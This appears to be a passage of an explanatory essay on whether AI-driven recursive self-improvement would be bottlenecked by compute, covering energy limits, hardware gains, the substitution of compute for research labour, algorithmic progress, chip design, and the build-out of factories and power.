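A GB200 rack uses roughly 120 kilowatts and performs at most 7.2 × 10^17 operations per second, so each operation takes about 1.7 × 10^-13 joules. That is almost 60 million times the Landauer limit for erasing one bit. A single operation erases many bits, so the true gap is smaller, but even at 1,000 bits per operation it would be nearly 60,000-fold.

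The forum post *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen* uses the limit to argue against a singularity. It adds that halving a calculation's running time more than doubles its energy use, because work never divides perfectly among processors and faster clocks use disproportionately more power. These are good reasons to rule out infinite growth, but not Loosemore and Goertzel's thousandfold rise, which would fit well within a 60,000-fold gap even if it all had to come from energy efficiency.

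Engineers may never approach the limit, however, because Landauer's formula leaves out the energy that chips use to move data. In principle, a computer could go below the limit by using reversible operations, which erase nothing, but nobody has built a practical reversible computer. The Landauer limit therefore shows that physics permits large gains, but not whether anyone can achieve them at a reasonable price.

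### Dettmers and Fu on the end of hardware gains

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist known for making AI models run on less memory, thinks the practical limit is very near. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), he argues that people who expect runaway self-improvement treat intelligence as an abstract idea and forget that computation is physical.

His argument starts with the movement of data. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but the efficiency of fetching data from a distance improves much less, so memory already takes up most of a chip's area. A manufacturer could easily add more arithmetic units, but they would sit idle waiting for data.

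In his view, GPUs reached their best performance for the money around 2018. Later gains came from one-time improvements, such as dedicated circuits for multiplying matrices, faster memory, and numbers stored in 16, then 8, then 4 bits. He thinks no such improvements remain. He expects better arrangements of chips within racks and data centres to keep helping until 2026 or 2027.

Dettmers adds that steady progress in any field needs exponentially growing resources. Exponentially better GPUs used to supply those resources, and without such GPUs, companies would have to pay the full exponential cost. He estimated that scaling had one or two years left. He argues that a superintelligence wouldn't change this because GPUs, the standard language model design and the software that runs these models are all close to their physical optimum.

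Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at the company Together AI, replied within days. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he argues that leading training runs use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could do, and that running a finished model often uses less than 10%. Models also lag behind hardware, and the ones people were judging in 2025 had been trained on older chips. HumanX's *Building for compute that doesn't exist yet but almost does*, which draws on Fu's argument, lists clusters ten times as large, chips two to three times as fast and efficiency gains of at least threefold. Multiplied together, these would give 60 to 90 times as much effective compute, but the tenfold increase in cluster size comes from buying more chips, which Dettmers never denied was possible.

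Fu's figures for idle capacity weaken Dettmers's argument less than they seem to. When a model generates text, the arithmetic units are mostly idle because they are waiting for data, which is the problem Dettmers himself describes. Better software can recover some of the loss by processing several users' requests together or by having a small model draft several tokens for the large one to check. But much of the idle capacity can't be used until memory gets faster. The unused capacity in training is more promising, though going from 20% to full use could give at most a fivefold gain.

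The 4-bit format is evidence for both of them. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports that the format made training a large model 1.9 times as fast as with 8-bit numbers, tripled peak output when running one, and reduced accuracy by about 1%. That is a large gain from a change Dettmers had already counted among the last. It is also hard to repeat, because 4 bits can be halved only twice more.

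Chips in 2026 have improved far more than Dettmers expected. In *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, Koparkar (2026) reports Nvidia's measurements of its new Vera Rubin racks on coding work by agents. The racks produced up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as GB300 racks, at one thirty-fifth of the cost per token. Nvidia made the comparison itself, on work the new racks were meant to do well, and most customers will get less than the maximum gain. Even a third of the reported gain would be hard to reconcile with Dettmers's claim that GPUs "will no longer improve meaningfully".

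Independent figures show a smaller but clear improvement. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Much of both increases came from buying more chips, but each unit of raw computing power also supported nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

Dettmers was more accurate about where the gains would come from. He had named the handling of stored text across a rack as one of the most important remaining problems, and the Rubin comparison is between whole racks running agents with long histories. In the previous step, from GB200 to GB300, arithmetic speed and memory capacity rose by half but memory bandwidth didn't rise, which also fits his account. If he is right that better rack design will add little after 2027, the next generation of chips should show it.

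If hardware stopped improving, further progress would become more expensive, but companies would still have their existing chips. Li and Bye estimate that chips built by the end of 2027 could run at least tens of millions of the strongest agents, and better software could still raise that number.

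## Whether the loop can run on software alone or must pass through chip-making

Tens of millions of AIs doing research would need the same chips to run on as their experiments. If a company couldn't get more chips, the extra researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results, and AI could then improve only about as fast as the world makes chips.

### Three loops

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of the research group Forethought distinguish three ways for AI to help produce better AI. It can write better software for existing chips, design better chips, or help to manufacture more of them. The loops have very different generation times, which are roughly these today:

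| Loop | What AI improves | Time for one round |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Training methods, data and code | Hours for the tools around a model, months for a new model |
| Chip design | What each chip can do | One to three years, including manufacture |
| Chip production | The number of chips | Two to five years for a new factory |

A software-only intelligence explosion wouldn't need new chip factories, but it would be limited to a fixed stock of chips. In their Forethought report, Eth and Davidson name limited compute for experiments and months-long training runs as obstacles, but they think there are plausible ways around both.

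Better AI also earns money that pays for more compute and data, and Cunningham and colleagues extend their model to include this. Self-sustaining acceleration then requires the software loop and these economic loops to add up to more than 1. By their figures, the software loop contributes about 0.59, so the economic loops would have to contribute more than about 0.41. Nobody knows whether they do, because that depends on five more quantities that economists would have to estimate. The economic loops would also be slower, because chips have to be made before a company can buy them.

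### Ten times the researchers and no more chips

AI research consists largely of experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training of models it released.

Suppose a laboratory gets ten times as many researchers but no additional chips. If every researcher needs a fixed number of chips to do anything useful, the newcomers have nothing to do and research goes no faster. If they can replace some experiments with careful thought, research may go several times faster.

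Economists describe the difference with the elasticity of substitution, which here is the percentage by which a cost-conscious laboratory would raise its ratio of compute to labour if labour became 1% more expensive relative to compute. If the elasticity is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Below 1, they are complements, and the scarce one eventually limits progress. Tadepalli's model has a similar number for different research tasks.

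The usual formula, with equal weight on compute and labour, is

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is research effort, K is experimental compute, L is labour and σ is the elasticity. For a laboratory with a fixed number of chips, it gives these results:

| Elasticity | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no change | no change |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
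| 0.7 | 2.4 times | 5 times |
| 0.83 | 2.8 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | no ceiling |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | no ceiling |

An elasticity of 0.83 is hard to tell from an elasticity of 1 when labour increases tenfold, but the difference is very large when labour increases a millionfold. So even a laboratory that had carefully measured the effect of a tenfold increase might not know whether it was heading for a ceiling.

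If the speed of research hit a ceiling, gains would shrink as ideas got harder to find. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that with an elasticity below 1, a software-only explosion can happen only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion without any help from AI, which they consider fairly implausible.

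### Budgets at four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from what AI companies bought. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay between 2014 and 2024. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, that suggests they could substitute one for the other. Using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that compute is not a serious bottleneck.

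But the models had also grown, so an experiment that was large in 2016 was tiny by 2024. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the calculation, replacing the amount of compute with the number of experiments near the size of the largest models. This time the elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in their model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of large experiments also grows.

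The results differ because a unit of computation became cheaper while a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive, even compared with wages. Labour's share of spending fell in both versions. Companies seem to have been replacing labour with compute in the version where compute gets cheaper, and paying more for experiments they couldn't do without in the version where experiments get more expensive.

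The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, although the second calculation was meant to measure the effect of that number. The fraction is also hard to reconcile with the estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments. Its exact size wouldn't matter if it had stayed the same, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. The staff numbers also included people who don't do research, and some of the wage figures came from job advertisements.

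Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies give teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. That would be expensive, so companies could instead ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Chan and colleagues conclude that, on the limited data available, a software-driven explosion isn't possible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but that it is unclear whether they have to.

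### Gains that appear at large scale

The history of algorithmic progress suggests that small experiments can be misleading. A 2024 study estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of that gain. They took a small modern model, removed its improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the small model's compute needs less than 10-fold. Adding published estimates for other improvements, such as better data, brought the total gain to less than 100-fold.

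They found that most of the missing gain came from two changes that help more as training runs get larger. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one piece at a time, to the Transformer design that nearly all language models now use. Their LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as their Transformer to reach a low standard, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. For a large training run of 2023, they extrapolated that the Transformer's advantage was about 350-fold.

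The other change came from a 2022 discovery that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little data. Correcting this produced a 3.7-fold gain at the same scale. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. That reconstruction still leaves a gap of 6.5 times.

If compute stopped growing, improvements like these would stop becoming more valuable. They would also be harder to discover, because an advance as important as the Transformer might look mediocre in every test a laboratory could run. Past rates of progress may therefore be a poor guide to what a million AI researchers could do with a fixed number of chips. Some of the progress that economic models attribute to research may have come from growth in compute.

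Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with a deliberately extreme model:

C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose algorithm quality and training compute are both 10, and capability is 100. If AI researchers raise algorithm quality to 1,000 without adding compute, capability stays at 100. It rises to 400 only when compute doubles to 20.

The real constraint is probably much less strict. The largest model that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million weights, so their figure for 2023 depends on a very long extrapolation. They also left out everything discovered after 2023, including most of the progress in training models to reason. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time for a model as good as GPT-2, which is small by today's standards, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. They attribute this to better algorithms, though faster chips also shorten training time.

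Even if compute stopped growing, companies could still use their existing chips to run a new method that works only at the scale of today's largest models. But such a method would be hard to find, because each full-sized test would occupy a large share of those chips.

### Getting more from each experiment

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Davidson calls a rough note, replies to the bottleneck argument. He points out that when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Software progress therefore supplies more experiments as well as more researchers.

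A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, and that better algorithms don't make more of those possible. Davidson responds that such experiments have been getting scarcer for ten years, because the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't. This is good evidence against an elasticity of zero, but weaker evidence about what would happen if compute stopped growing, because compute grew throughout those ten years.

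Sceptics often take an elasticity from other industries. Researchers at Epoch AI used an estimate of 0.7 from American manufacturing, which implies a ceiling of about five times the present speed. Davidson objects that such estimates come from factories where the ratio of workers to machines varied by only about a factor of two, and that they don't cover workers becoming cleverer. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

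Davidson thinks the elasticity most likely lies between 0.83 and 1, so any ceiling would be at least 32 times the present speed. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that better software alone could achieve the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute in less than a year. That gain is far larger than Chan and colleagues require for an intelligence explosion, so he would presumably give their version higher odds.

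Researchers can now measure how well AI chooses experiments, at least on small problems. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave eight research problems to 20 AI models and 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Each attempt had 40 hours of compute on one H100 chip. The model or expert decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. The same AI coding agent ran everyone's experiments, which separates the choice of experiments from programming skill.

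The best human attempts used 2.3 times as much compute as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach comparable scores (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). For this kind of work, replacing the expert with the model was like switching to a chip 2.3 times as fast. The advantage of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

The quality of the final results, regardless of the compute used, has improved much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months throughout with no sign of acceleration. AI is quickly getting better at reaching a good result with little compute, but its ability to find a much better result is improving more slowly. The problems also had quick feedback and fitted on a single chip, so they can't show whether a model would save as much compute when the only convincing test is a huge training run.

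Faster chips don't help an agent that plans its experiments badly. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) tested an AI agent on eight research tasks, first with older chips and then with H100s. An automated reviewer's average score for the agent's papers fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. Compute evidently wasn't the main limit for that agent. Compute would become a limit as agents got better at planning, because they would have more ideas worth testing.

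OpenAI increased the share of its research compute used for AI coding systems 100-fold, which suggests that it expected more progress from them than from additional experiments. But the share may have started out tiny, and a company can't keep moving chips from experiments to coding systems indefinitely, because the systems would eventually have too few experiments to learn from.

### Whether two limits at once would be a coincidence

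Loosemore and Goertzel addressed a similar objection, that experiments are inherently slow. They accepted that some work can't be hurried, but argued that the world was clearly short of good scientists. Companies complained that researchers were scarce and expensive, not that experiments took too long. Loosemore and Goertzel thought it would be an implausible coincidence if research had also reached the limit on how fast anyone can do experiments.

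They also expected extra scientists to invent quicker experiments. For example, an AI studying chip-making might not have to wait for a silicon crystal to grow, because it could learn the same thing from many tiny tests.

This is a good argument against an absolute limit, since it would be surprising if people had already found the fastest possible way to do every experiment. But research can also run into a practical limit, because a laboratory has only so many chips in a given year. Shortages of chips and scientists can hold research back at the same time, because a company that can buy either will keep spending until another dollar on chips brings about as much progress as another dollar on staff. At that point, adding only researchers will help less and less.

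The claim about quicker experiments has held up better, since Claude Opus 5.5 got comparable results from less than half the compute. That is still far short of the thousandfold speed-up Loosemore and Goertzel had in mind. They admitted that nobody can fully understand this limit in advance, and they expected to find it "further up the road, out of sight".

### How long a shortage of compute would last

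Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models software progress and physical limits separately. Like the model of Cunningham and colleagues, his has a threshold. The effect of an improvement grows from one development cycle to the next only if a certain number exceeds 1. In the simplest version of the model, buying more chips speeds up research but doesn't change this number.

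The length of the cycle limits how fast improvements can build on each other. If the number is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the effect of an improvement can grow at most 1.5-fold every six months, however much research a company does. Laboratories can also pass the threshold together even if none does alone. If two laboratories each have a number of 0.7 and pass on improvements worth 0.4 to each other, their combined number is 1.1. The same arithmetic would apply to an AI company and a chip designer that improved each other's work.

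Burtsev then adds the condition that a new AI system is usable only if there is enough compute to run it. In his illustration, superintelligence requires 100 times as much compute as human-level AI, and the available compute grows at a continuous rate of 0.25 a year, or about 28%. If there is just enough compute for human-level AI at the start, the wait for superintelligence is

ln(100) / 0.25 ≈ 18 years

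Spare capacity shortens the wait to just under 16 years with twice as much compute as human-level AI needs, and to about 10 years with eight times as much. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, the software takes about 12 years to get from human level to superintelligence. Hardware would then add almost four years if there were twice as much compute as needed, but no delay if there were eight times as much.

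Burtsev assumed all these figures for illustration, and compute is growing much faster than 28% a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a 100-fold increase takes less than four years.

Better algorithms could shorten the wait further by reducing the amount of compute required. Burtsev's 100-fold requirement already allows for this. If we instead treat it as the requirement with today's methods, and suppose that better methods cut it to a third every year, the waiting times are:

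| Growth of compute | Methods stay the same | Requirement falls threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 28% a year | 18 years | 3.4 years |
| 3.3-fold a year | 3.9 years | 2 years |

The 3.4 years is probably too optimistic. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, methods improved so quickly partly because compute was growing quickly, and they would improve more slowly if compute growth fell to 28% a year. Automated research could speed up their improvement. The answer therefore depends largely on whether companies can keep increasing the supply of chips.

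### What AI does in chip design

AI has helped to design commercial chips for several years. Google's AlphaChip places the blocks of circuitry on a chip, which affects how much wire is needed to connect them. Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that AlphaChip had placed 25 blocks of the company's Trillium AI chip, using 6.2% less wire than human experts. On an earlier chip, it had placed 10 blocks and used 3.2% less wire than the experts. Andrew Kahng and Igor Markov, who work on chip-design software, have disputed whether the method is better than existing tools.

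Nvidia used AI to design small arithmetic circuits. It reported in 2022 that some were 25% smaller than equally fast circuits from standard design software, and that its H100 chip contained almost 13,000 AI-designed circuits. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary parts from a circuit that Google planned to use in a later AI chip.

These gains are useful but small relative to a whole chip. Making an arithmetic circuit 25% smaller doesn't make the chip 25% better, because such circuits take up only part of its area. Improving software for existing chips brings quicker results. Whitfill and Wu mention that AlphaEvolve found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1%. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, 1% is about three days of ordinary progress.

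AI could do much more by shortening the design process. Engineers spend a large part of it checking for errors, because a mistake found after manufacture can take months to fix. Computers can simulate a chip and test whether it behaves correctly, so this work suits today's coding agents. In 2025, two leaders of the AlphaChip project, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, founded Ricursive Intelligence to speed up chip design with AI.

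Even if AI could design chips instantly, they would still have to be manufactured. Suppose a new chip takes two years to design and another year to manufacture and install in large numbers. Cutting the design time to zero would make the loop three times as fast, but each round would still take a year, and better design software couldn't shorten it further.

### Factories and power

Chip factories are among the slowest parts of the process. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started mass production there in late 2024. Once a factory is running, making an advanced chip takes roughly three months and more than a thousand steps. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns, and it has its own long chain of suppliers.

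Data centres also need electricity. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American power project completed in 2023 took nearly five years to go from requesting a grid connection to operating. Much of that time went on studies, permits and waiting for equipment. A better AI could do the studies quickly, but it couldn't get transformers delivered sooner unless it also sped up their manufacture.

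Companies can shorten some of these delays if they are in enough of a hurry. In 2024, xAI installed 100,000 chips in Memphis in 122 days by using an empty factory and bringing in gas turbines for power. This supports Loosemore and Goertzel's view that money and ingenuity can shorten processes that look inherently slow. But TSMC had already made those chips, so installing them quickly did not increase the supply.

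Local opposition also causes delays. Cunningham and colleagues report that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Over three years, the cancelled projects were worth $85 billion.

AI might raise the output of existing factories faster than anyone could build new ones. For example, it could look for the causes of defects so that more of the chips on each silicon wafer work. If 70% of them work now, eliminating every defect would yield 43% more working chips. At the recent growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, the world's stock of AI computing power grows by 43% in less than four months.
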